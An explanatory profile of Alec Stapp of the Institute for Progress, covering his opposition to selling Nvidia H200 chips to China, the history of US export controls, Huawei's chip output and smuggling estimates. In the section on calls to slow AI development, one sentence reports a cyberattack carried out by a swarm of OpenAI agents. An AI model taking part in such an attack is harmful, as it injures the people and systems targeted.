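# Alec Stapp on chip export controls and American AI policy

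## Who is Alec Stapp, and where does he stand on AI risk?

Alec Stapp is an American policy analyst who co-founded the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C., in 2022 and now runs it. He argues, often in short public posts, that the United States should keep its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. He also wants the country to build power plants, data centers and chip factories faster, and to admit more skilled immigrants. IFP publishes long reports on the same subjects, but other people wrote most of them. It matters whether a claim comes from Stapp, a colleague or IFP as an institution, because they may back the same policy with very different amounts of evidence.

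### From Mercatus to the Institute for Progress

Stapp has a bachelor's degree from the University of Arizona and a master's in economics from George Mason University. After an operations job at a start-up, he held fellowships at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason, and the Niskanen Center, a moderate think tank in Washington. He joined the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) in March 2019, where his interests were technology policy, antitrust law and data privacy, according to ICLE's page *Alec Stapp*. He then became director of technology policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats. Caleb Watney, who directed innovation policy there, also had a master's in economics from George Mason and had held a Mercatus fellowship. The two launched IFP in January 2022.

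In *Progress is a policy choice*, Stapp and Watney (2022) wrote that the mission of IFP, then a new think tank, was to "accelerate scientific, technological, and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future." IFP works in five areas: infrastructure, biotechnology, high-skilled immigration, emerging technology (including AI) and metascience, the study of how science funding and scientific institutions could produce more breakthroughs. Its staff publish research, advise federal agencies and brief people in Congress.

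IFP takes no money from corporations or foreign governments. Its *Team* page lists four foundations among its backers: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation. The ban on corporate gifts matters in the chip debate because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and its big customers stand to gain or lose a great deal from export rules. Foundations could still influence IFP, however. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, makes grants on US AI policy and has its own views. Most of IFP's funding isn't tied to specific projects, so foundations aren't paying for particular reports, but IFP depends on grants and has good reason to want them renewed.

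Watney, IFP's former co-head, left in the summer of 2026 for that same funder, Coefficient Giving. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) puts him in charge of the foundation's work on US AI policy, its Abundance & Growth Fund and its government relations. It also describes the foundation as an early supporter of IFP. Because Watney now oversees AI policy grants at a foundation that has funded IFP, praise from either organization for the other deserves somewhat less weight.

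The founders had divided the work. According to Coefficient Giving, Watney managed metascience, high-skilled immigration and AI. That would leave Stapp with infrastructure and biotechnology, the two areas he has mostly written about. Stapp is now sole chief executive, and Tim Fist, who used to direct emerging technology policy, is president. IFP's profile page, *Alec Stapp*, still listed him as "co-CEO" in August 2026, a month after the foundation announced Watney's move.

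### How he thinks policy changes

IFP picks issues that are important, tractable and neglected. An issue is tractable if there is an opportunity to make progress now, and neglected if few other people are working on it. IFP uses the test to choose between whole fields, such as skilled immigration and health-care reform, and then again within a field. On immigration, for example, a think tank could press Congress for comprehensive reform or ask an agency to clarify the rules for a little-used visa. The second option needs no vote in Congress, and hardly anyone outside immigration law will notice it.

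The founders explained their tactics for this in a February 2022 interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, with Watney answering for both. He wanted IFP to sit somewhere between complete obscurity and a loud activist campaign, and he endorsed the "Secret Congress" theory, which holds that the issues most likely to move are often the ones that cable news ignores. According to the theory, once a president publicly takes up a cause, its passage counts as a win for the president, which gives members of the other party a reason to vote no even if they could have accepted the policy. A dull technical provision rarely provokes that reaction, so the parties can bargain over it.

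Stapp explains his own thinking in a review essay, *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy*, which IFP posted in April 2024. In political science, a policy entrepreneur is someone who spends time and reputation on getting a government to adopt a particular idea. "Vetocracy" is political scientist Francis Fukuyama's word for a system in which so many people can block a decision that little gets done. The essay reviews *Recoding America* by Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America and served as a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama administration. In the opening, which is also on American Affairs' *Alec Stapp* page, Stapp counts himself in Pahlka's camp, the people who want to improve state capacity, which he defines as "the ability of the government to accomplish its policy goals."

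If the trouble is usually the number of people who can say no, a campaigner may do better to give a finished plan to an official who already has the legal power to act than to try to win a national argument. IFP applied this approach to AI in an October 2026 report, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. IFP's front page, *A think tank for accelerating scientific, technological, and industrial progress*, summarizes the report's argument that the government could double the current lead by the end of 2027 with authorities it already has.

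Chip exports are a harder case for the founders' theory because the issue is neither neglected nor quiet. By late 2025 the president himself was deciding which Nvidia chips could go to China, the company was lobbying hard, and the national press was following the issue closely. A defender of IFP's approach might plausibly reply that a small think tank can still help with technical work done out of public view, such as drafting the conditions of a license. Even so, on his best-known subject Stapp is arguing in the kind of public fight that the theory suggests outsiders will lose.

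### Dealing with Biden and Trump

The same theory implies working with both parties, and Stapp's record under two presidents is a test of whether he does. During the Biden administration, he twice responded to agencies' requests for public input. In December 2022, he made the case to the Environmental Protection Agency for research into far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that could kill airborne germs in occupied rooms. In October 2023, he advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on rules for research with certain pathogens. His 2022 writing on permits presented reform as a way to speed up decarbonization, an argument that appeals more to Democrats than to Republicans. A year later, in *A Grand Bargain for Permitting Reform*, he sought a deal that both parties could accept.

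*Biosecurity in the Trump Era*, which carries Stapp's name, set out five steps for the incoming administration two weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. IFP (2025) also responded as an institution to the new government's request for ideas on AI, proposing Special Compute Zones where AI data centers and their power supply would get faster federal approval. Fortune later quoted Stapp on a White House science report, according to a newsletter covering July 2026 (IFP, 2026). He praised the administration's experiments in funding research but complained that the report had missed the country's biggest advantage, its ability to attract and keep foreign scientists.

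Stapp has opposed Trump outright on chip exports. In December 2025, Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Stapp called the decision a "massive own goal" in a post that thezvi reproduced in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*.

This is decent evidence that Stapp will both advise and criticize whoever holds office. It is much weaker evidence that either side listens, since anyone may answer an agency's request for comment. The best case for influence is the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a bipartisan law of July 2026 that aims to expand the supply of homes. IFP says its infrastructure team "successfully argued for a more pro-supply package," but this is IFP's assessment of its own work, and it doesn't mention Stapp. Coefficient Giving praises an "incredible track record," but it is a funder and was announcing that it had hired one of the founders.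 IFP has at least had ties to both sides. Its outside board members have included Zachary Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and Dan Correa of the Federation of American Scientists.

### AI chips and the first controls

An AI chip is a processor that does a vast number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. An AI model consists of billions of numerical settings. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error and adjusts the settings to reduce it. Almost all of that work is multiplication and addition. One chip is far too slow for a large model, so developers link thousands, and training speed depends on how fast the chips exchange data as well as how fast each one calculates. The same kind of chip then runs the finished model for its users. This computing power is usually called compute,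 and a lab with more of it can train bigger models and run more experiments. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese labs to American export controls and scarcer capital. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, while Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion across three years.

US export controls forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a government license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces them, began restricting AI chips for China in October 2022. A chip needed a license if it exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but much the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection threshold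 and judged chips by their total processing power and their power per unit of chip area, to keep buyers from getting around the limit with many small, dense chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with processing power low enough to pass. The 2022 rules also covered chipmaking equipment. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links the equipment ban to limits on both the quality and the quantity of China's own chips.

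### What he has written under his own name

IFP lists twelve pieces under Stapp's name, dated from January 2022 to November 2024, and none is about chips or export controls. Five are listed under infrastructure, including the policy entrepreneur essay and his writing on permits and environmental review. Four are on biotechnology, all about pandemics or dangerous pathogens. One is on skilled immigration, and another launches the institute. The only piece under emerging technology, from March 2022, presents the rocket company SpaceX as an underrated strategic asset.

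The AI chip work on IFP's site appears under names other than Stapp's, mainly Tim Fist's. According to IFP's *Tim Fist* page, he was head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, which makes AI hardware, and a senior machine learning engineer at a software company before he moved to the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank. Saif Khan, a technology fellow at IFP, also speaks on the subject. Bloomberg asked him to comment on two export rules affecting sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, as IFP (2026) reported in its June newsletter.

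The head of a think tank normally raises money, hires specialists and argues in public for what they produce, but this affects how to read Stapp. A post of a few lines has room for his conclusion and perhaps one figure. A colleague will usually have done any calculation behind the figure, and Stapp does not necessarily accept every assumption in it. An error in an IFP estimate counts against him only to the extent that he relied on it.

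### Catastrophic risk and the calls to slow down

Searches found no statements by Stapp about catastrophic risk from AI, AI regulation beyond chips and permits, the AI safety community (people who work to prevent AI disasters), or the calls made between September and November 2026 to slow AI development.

Those calls were hard for anyone in AI policy to miss. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) described the days around it as a frenzy of headlines about AI safety. Anthropic had reported attempts to misuse its models for weapons, another cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents had been reported, and talk of doomsday was loudest inside the AI firms.

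Stapp's position on chips is weak evidence of his view on AI risk, because people who disagree about how fast to build AI can support the same export rule. Someone who wants America to build advanced AI as fast as possible has a reason to keep chips from China, because it protects the American lead. Someone who wants to slow down also has a reason, because a country with a long lead can pause for safety work without falling behind.

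Stapp's connections are also a poor guide to his views on AI risk, since none of them is a statement by him about AI. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, popularized the "important, tractable, neglected" test. It also did much to build the AI safety field, in which Coefficient Giving has long been a major funder.

The closest Stapp's own work comes to AI risk is his writing on biology. He co-wrote the promise to speed up progress "while safeguarding humanity's future," and he takes the safeguarding seriously when he writes about pathogens. In January 2024 he urged Congress to improve oversight of laboratories that hold dangerous germs and toxins by strengthening the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates them. He evidently doesn't object to all government restraints on risky science, but that doesn't establish how he would reason about AI.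 Pandemics are well documented over a long history, while much of the argument about catastrophic AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so a person can consistently favor strict rules for pathogens and doubt the case for them in AI.

In November 2026, IFP's front page described its work in terms of breakthrough discoveries, top talent and the capacity to build, without the safeguarding clause. That may not reflect a change in priorities, since organizations rewrite their websites for many reasons and IFP has kept working on hazards. IFP reported that in June 2026 it joined the Foundation for American Innovation in organizing an open letter that urged Congress to require companies to screen DNA orders, so that nobody could buy the makings of a bioweapon. Amodei signed it, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In August IFP published 23 "low-regret"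 recommendations on how the government should prepare for AI systems that increasingly do AI research themselves. Two of its staff, Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis, have estimated that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, needs $84 million a year to do the job the Trump administration has given it.

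## Why does he oppose selling advanced AI chips to China?

In his "massive own goal" post, Stapp wrote that the H200 was six times more powerful than the H20, until then the best chip approved for China. He called America's compute advantage "the main thing keeping us ahead of China in AI" and asked why anyone would throw it away.

Stapp argues that AI will greatly affect which country is more powerful, and that compute limits how fast AI can progress. In his view, America has far more compute than China, and each advanced chip sold to China narrows the gap.

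Stapp takes the link between AI and national power for granted. His short post doesn't explain why a lead in compute matters, but his IFP colleagues do. Khan, Burga and others (2025) argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* that a large lead lets American companies train better models, supports more AI companies and cloud providers, and lets trained models spend longer on hard problems. The compute used to run models could matter most if AI systems take over more AI research.

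Stapp's claim that compute is "the main thing" constraining Chinese labs is stronger than his argument requires. Brookings traced their compute shortage partly to scarcer capital, so a lab with permission to buy chips might still be unable to afford as many as its American rivals. But selling chips to China would still harm the US strategically as long as compute is one serious constraint.

### From the H20 to the H200

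Nvidia's H20 chip had slow processing but plenty of fast memory, and in early 2025 the company could still sell it freely in China. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, when the Institute for Progress urged BIS to stop the shipments. Officials had written the export limits when inference, or running a finished model, mattered little to building new ones. By 2025 developers were using inference to generate training data and improve models' reasoning, and the H20 was 20 percent faster at it than the H100, which the US had banned from sale to China.

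IFP also made a legal argument based on a separate rule, which forbade supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. IFP calculated that to stay under the limit, the buyers would have to spread their order over about 500 data centers with fewer than 2,700 chips in each. It was hard to believe they would do this, because AI companies gain so much from grouping chips together.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20, citing the supercomputer risk. This isn't much evidence of IFP's influence, since there were already reports that officials had new H20 rules ready. But in July the administration said it would let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then blocked imports of the chip, ostensibly to help domestic suppliers.

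The B30A came next, with roughly half the performance of Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip at roughly half the price. A Chinese lab could make up for the lower performance by buying more chips. An earlier IFP report, which Khan and colleagues summarize, estimated that matching an American training cluster with B30As would cost about 20 percent more. Trump refused to release the chip in autumn 2025 and said that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips.

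Trump approved the H200 weeks later, on condition that the government received a 25 percent share. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, stayed off limits. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule under which it reviews each license application separately. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explained that the government takes its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China.

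### Is the H200 really six times as powerful?

Stapp's figure probably came from his colleagues, who had just described the H200 as "almost 6x as powerful" as the H20. They were comparing processing speed. The H200 can do 1,979 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. Nvidia's figure for the H20 is 296 trillion. That makes the H200 about 6.7 times as fast, so "almost 6x" may refer only to the increase, which is 5.7 times the H20's speed.

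TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, says the H200 is 13 times as fast as the H20, but it seems to have compared the H200's best-case speed with the H20's ordinary speed. Nvidia advertises a best-case speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200, which the chip can reach only if half the numbers in part of the calculation are zeros that it can skip. That is 13.4 times the H20's ordinary speed of 296 trillion. When both chips are measured the same way, the H200 is a little under seven times as fast.

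Even that ratio applies mainly to training. During inference, a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H200's memory is only about a fifth faster than the H20's. Stapp's "6x more powerful" is therefore fair for training but misleading for much inference. IFP expected inference to take up to two thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

The H200 was already a generation old, which could be an argument for allowing its sale, but in December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on chips from its generation, Hopper. Nvidia advertised its newer Blackwell systems as 30 times better at inference, a figure that Khan and colleagues cut to 1.7. They divided it by two because Nvidia had tested the chips with different number formats, by 3.5 because it had assumed poor connections between the H200s, and by 2.5 because H200s are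 cheaper. The adjustment for connections is the least certain, because it assumes either an H200 setup that Nvidia no longer seems to sell or work that doesn't need one. Khan and colleagues also accept that Blackwell keeps a fivefold advantage on the jobs that suit it best.

### How much of the lead would sales give away?

Khan and colleagues used nine scenarios for H200 sales to estimate each country's share of the AI compute produced in 2026. They assumed China would spend as much as in their B30A scenarios but get 70 percent as much compute. They also allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some smuggling of Blackwell chips.

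Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while H200s can't use anything below 8-bit. If American labs learn to use the 4-bit format widely, their lead over Chinese labs will grow.

| Chip sold | Format used on Blackwells | US lead without sales or smuggling | US lead after large sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 8-bit | 21 times | 4.0 to 1.3 times |
| H200 | 4-bit | 49 times | 6.7 to 2.1 times |
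| B30A | Not separated | 31 times | 4.0 times, or China ahead by 1.1 times |

The ranges are wide because nobody knew how much China would buy. (The report's summary gives the lowest H200 figure as 1.2, not 1.3.) More importantly, the ranges cover only one year's production. America would keep the chips it had already installed, so its total lead would shrink more slowly than the table suggests.

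The H200 rows are also based on unlimited sales, which the government never allowed. The January rule caps exports of a chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. IFP later estimated that cap at about one million chips, which would still give Chinese labs around four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply in 2026.

### Where sales stand

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026. More Chinese companies had American licenses by July, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licenses from Beijing, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them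 outside mainland China.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, that would be about 90,000 H200s, less than a tenth of IFP's ceiling. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

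IFP's staff correctly expected Chinese companies to want the H200, and orders exceeded two million by January 2026. But they also expected Beijing to let most of those companies buy the chips, and it did not. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation came closer to predicting this in December 2025, when he said opponents could at most hope that China's leaders would block the chips for them, though he wasn't counting on it.

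So the approval has given away much less of the American lead than unrestricted sales would have. This is weak evidence that Stapp was wrong to oppose the approval, because the restraint came from Beijing, which could change its mind. Counting only deliveries to the mainland also understates what Chinese companies gained, since these companies can use chips in other countries over the internet. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to restrict this remote access.

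### Does a chip for China cost America one?

Stapp's post is about what China gains. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines what American buyers lose, which depends on whether the chips come from existing stock or new production.

Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. IFP found only weak evidence that exporting this stock would leave American buyers short, but couldn't rule it out. H200s sold online in the US for $30,000 to $34,000, so some Americans might have wanted them at the $27,000 reportedly offered to China, and the cost of renting one had risen over the year.

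New chips are different because an H200 needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging step that joins them, and suppliers of all three had more orders than they could fill. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to Rubin chips for American customers. If so, a new order from China could presumably lead Nvidia to move capacity back.

The Institute for Progress used the chips' memory requirements to estimate how much processing power America would forgo by selling H200s to China. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could go into 75,000 B200s. Because each B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H200, America would forgo 1.7 units of processing power for every unit China received. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that memory makers can't expand production at all and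 that every B200 would have gone to an American customer. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If only that share of the B200s had stayed there, the loss would still be about 1.3 units for each one China gained.

This argument is stronger than the one based on forecasts of Chinese demand, because it rests on shortages that manufacturers reported. It also makes the Hong Kong stockpile look worse. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, and any still in storage used scarce memory without giving either country more computing power.

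Congress had already considered a remedy, the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, arguing that the company wasn't depriving American customers of chips. Negotiators left the act out of the final bill that December.

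The January rule kept part of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. But BIS gave no method for checking this, so IFP proposed one, with a list of questions for exporters and their suppliers. Certification also depends on careful review, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

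Congress may now pass a different bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the new defense bill. The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Sales of the H200, the chip Stapp objected to, would still be allowed case by case.

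### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the controls hurt America. He argues that selling chips in China would make Chinese developers depend on American technology, while blocking sales gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to catch up. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues more broadly that America wins by getting as much of the world as possible to build on its "tech stack" of chips, models and cloud services.

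This argument has some merit, because developers write software around the chips they use, and expert users find the faults. Khan and colleagues concede that a total ban might, in theory, push China's best labs to improve Huawei's software. But they reply that Beijing has already made DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, work with Huawei, and that better software won't help much if Huawei can't make enough chips. Dependence on Nvidia also doesn't extend to the rest of the stack, since a Chinese lab that buys H200s will use them to run Chinese models. Labs can change chip suppliers too, and Anthropic already uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

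Dario Amodei made the most direct reply in January 2026. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote, in a post quoted in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He thought China would build its own chip industry either way and that sales would only help it in the meantime. Both Huang and Amodei have money at stake, since Nvidia wants the customers and Anthropic competes with the labs that would get the chips. But Beijing's actions since then fit Amodei's account better. It is rationing imports of the H200 even though Chinese companies are short of compute, so it is plainly trying to avoid the dependence that Huang's strategy relies on.

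Chip companies also use sales of current chips to pay for developing the next generation. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) warned that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and benefit Chinese competitors. Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, prefers targeted enforcement.

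For now, Nvidia seems to lose little by forgoing sales to China, because it can't meet demand for its chips. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025, but in March 2026 he expected Nvidia to sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and still fall short of demand. Castro's concern would carry more weight if supply caught up and Nvidia had to look for buyers.

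Stapp's case is strongest if AI becomes decisive soon. If systems that can do most AI research are a year or two away, a temporary lead in compute could grow into a lasting one, and a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s would come too late. One year's chips matter less if AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, and market share and research budgets matter more. His case would still have some force then, because American companies waiting for chips lose out when factories fill Chinese orders first.

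### Is the race the problem?

Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, telling Huang on December 3, 2026, that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence." Stapp's talk of keeping "ahead of China" reflects the same view of AI as a race, which some critics reject altogether.

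Chow (2026), in *Nvidia's China Contradiction Versus the National-Security Oligarchy*, sees an alliance of convenience between security officials and rich technology companies. The officials hope that AI will give America an edge in an arms race with China, and that the companies will give them the political support they are losing from the public. Chow sees the outcry over Nvidia as partly an attempt by China hawks to regain influence over a weakened Trump. The newsletter that published the essay linked it to *The Rivalry Peril*, a book about the dangers of competition between great powers.

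The danger is real, because a government that believes it must win has a reason to skip safety tests, and a rival that believes it is losing has a reason to take drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan, where one company makes almost 90 percent of the most advanced chips. But Chow's point about motives doesn't show whether chip sales are wise. It also applies less well to IFP, which takes no corporate money, than to an AI company that lobbies for controls on its competitors.

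After the H200 decision, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, complained that people had invoked the race with China to justify federal spending, weaker environmental laws and limits on state regulation, yet the government was now giving up the measure that affected the race most. He took this as a sign that the talk of a race was more about money. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) similarly argued that Washington can't claim to want to win while it protects loopholes for China.

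Half of this charge could be made against Stapp, because he wants faster environmental reviews and IFP uses competition with China to argue for building data centers. But he also opposed the sale, so he is at least consistent.

The argument against selling the chips doesn't depend on there being an AI race, either. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for limits on AI development but also attacked Huang's sales to China, arguing that the Chinese military shouldn't be able to use American technology against the United States.

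## Do the chip controls work, and how would they be tightened?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, released the previous September, and DeepSeek had used far less compute than American labs. Some people took this as proof the export controls were futile. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who couldn't get enough chips had learned to use them more efficiently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also thought DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls.

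Tim Fist gave IFP's reply in testimony to the House Science Committee that April. Fist (2025) argued that DeepSeek's best work matched American models from mid-2024, which put the company about eight months behind. DeepSeek had also relied on American chips. It said it had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections that the October 2022 limits did not cover. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says the Commerce Department realized its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. DeepSeek therefore showed what a good lab could do with chips the first controls allowed, not what it could do under the later rules. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says the company probably also broke the separate limit on Chinese supercomputers when it linked its chips together.

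Fist was less convincing on cost. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's chips at $5.6 million, about a tenth of what an equivalent American model had cost eight months earlier. Fist replied that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold every year, so V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend. But that rate implies only about a 2.5-fold fall in eight months, so by Fist's numbers DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of about four.

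Chips still matter, because even a lab with efficient methods can do more with a bigger cluster. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that funding had never been the company's problem and that "it's the embargo on high-end chips" that held it back.

Chinese labs have kept pace with American ones since then but haven't overtaken them. In December 2026 the best openly released models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. That gap is much smaller than the gap in chips, perhaps partly because Chinese labs train their models on answers from American models, which is called distillation. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee that they do this on a large scale. So the gap between the models is a poor measure of whether the chip controls work.

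DeepSeek's choice of hardware may be a better one. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, which it had optimized for Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that these chips were used for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't specify which stage. It could have been pre-training, which takes most of the compute, or the work that follows.

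### Are the controls making China self-sufficient?

V4 fits the warning that a country cut off from Nvidia will learn to do without it. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chipmaking. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* took the forecast seriously and judged that controls could slow such efforts but not stop them. Huawei now has customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites analysts who thought Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years.

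IFP's staff answer that Huawei can't make enough chips for this to matter much. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI compute as American companies in 2026. They measured output by the number of B300s, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, that would have the same processing power. American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, including chips they design and have manufactured in Taiwan, and Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000.

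The Huawei range comes from two outside forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half in 2026, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by about two thirds.

Bloomberg's figure was closer than IFP's to Epoch AI's current estimate, which is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with as much processing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. At IFP's conversion rate that is about 230,000 B300-equivalents, well above the top of IFP's range. But American output has also grown faster than IFP expected. Epoch puts Huawei's output at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia accounts for about 60 percent of American AI compute, as IFP assumed, Huawei's output is roughly 2.3 percent of the American total, close to what IFP predicted.

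The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result with assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its compute output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch thinks that half of this year's 1.5 million chips use slower memory. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. That leaves about 240,000 with high-bandwidth memory made in China. The stockpile should run out this year, and Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese memory.

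Processors limit Huawei's output less than memory does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could supply millions of Ascend processors a month with no more than a third of its advanced capacity for 2026. Huawei's output could therefore jump if Chinese memory makers improve quickly. Epoch modeled an optimistic case for 2030 in which 18 times as much silicon goes into Chinese high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

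It's harder to say what Huawei would have done without the controls. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions, so its drive for self-reliance didn't begin with AI chips. But Khan and colleagues conceded that the controls give Chinese labs a reason to improve Huawei's software, and Epoch thinks the labs' feedback could also help Huawei design better chips. The controls have most likely increased demand for Chinese chips while holding back supply. Supply matters more over the next few years because Huawei already sells about as many chips as it can make.

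### How many chips do smugglers get into China?

A smuggler needs a buyer outside China whom an American exporter has no obvious reason to refuse, often a new company in Southeast Asia. The buyer orders servers and passes them to brokers, who sell them in China, where trading in them is legal. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme of this kind, which ran through Malaysia. Trade records also show an odd gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

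Fist has worked on this question for years. In a 2025 paper for CNAS, his former employer, he and Erich Grunewald found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. They estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 20,000 to 800,000.

Adamson and colleagues used that estimate to assume that smugglers take 4 percent of American AI chip output. In their 2026 scenarios, that comes to 276,000 B300-equivalents, well above the 167,000 they expected from all Chinese chipmakers combined. Smuggling on that scale would cut the American advantage in new compute from 31 times to less than 12 times.

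Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that had reportedly gone missing outside China and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers inside China by their likely sales.

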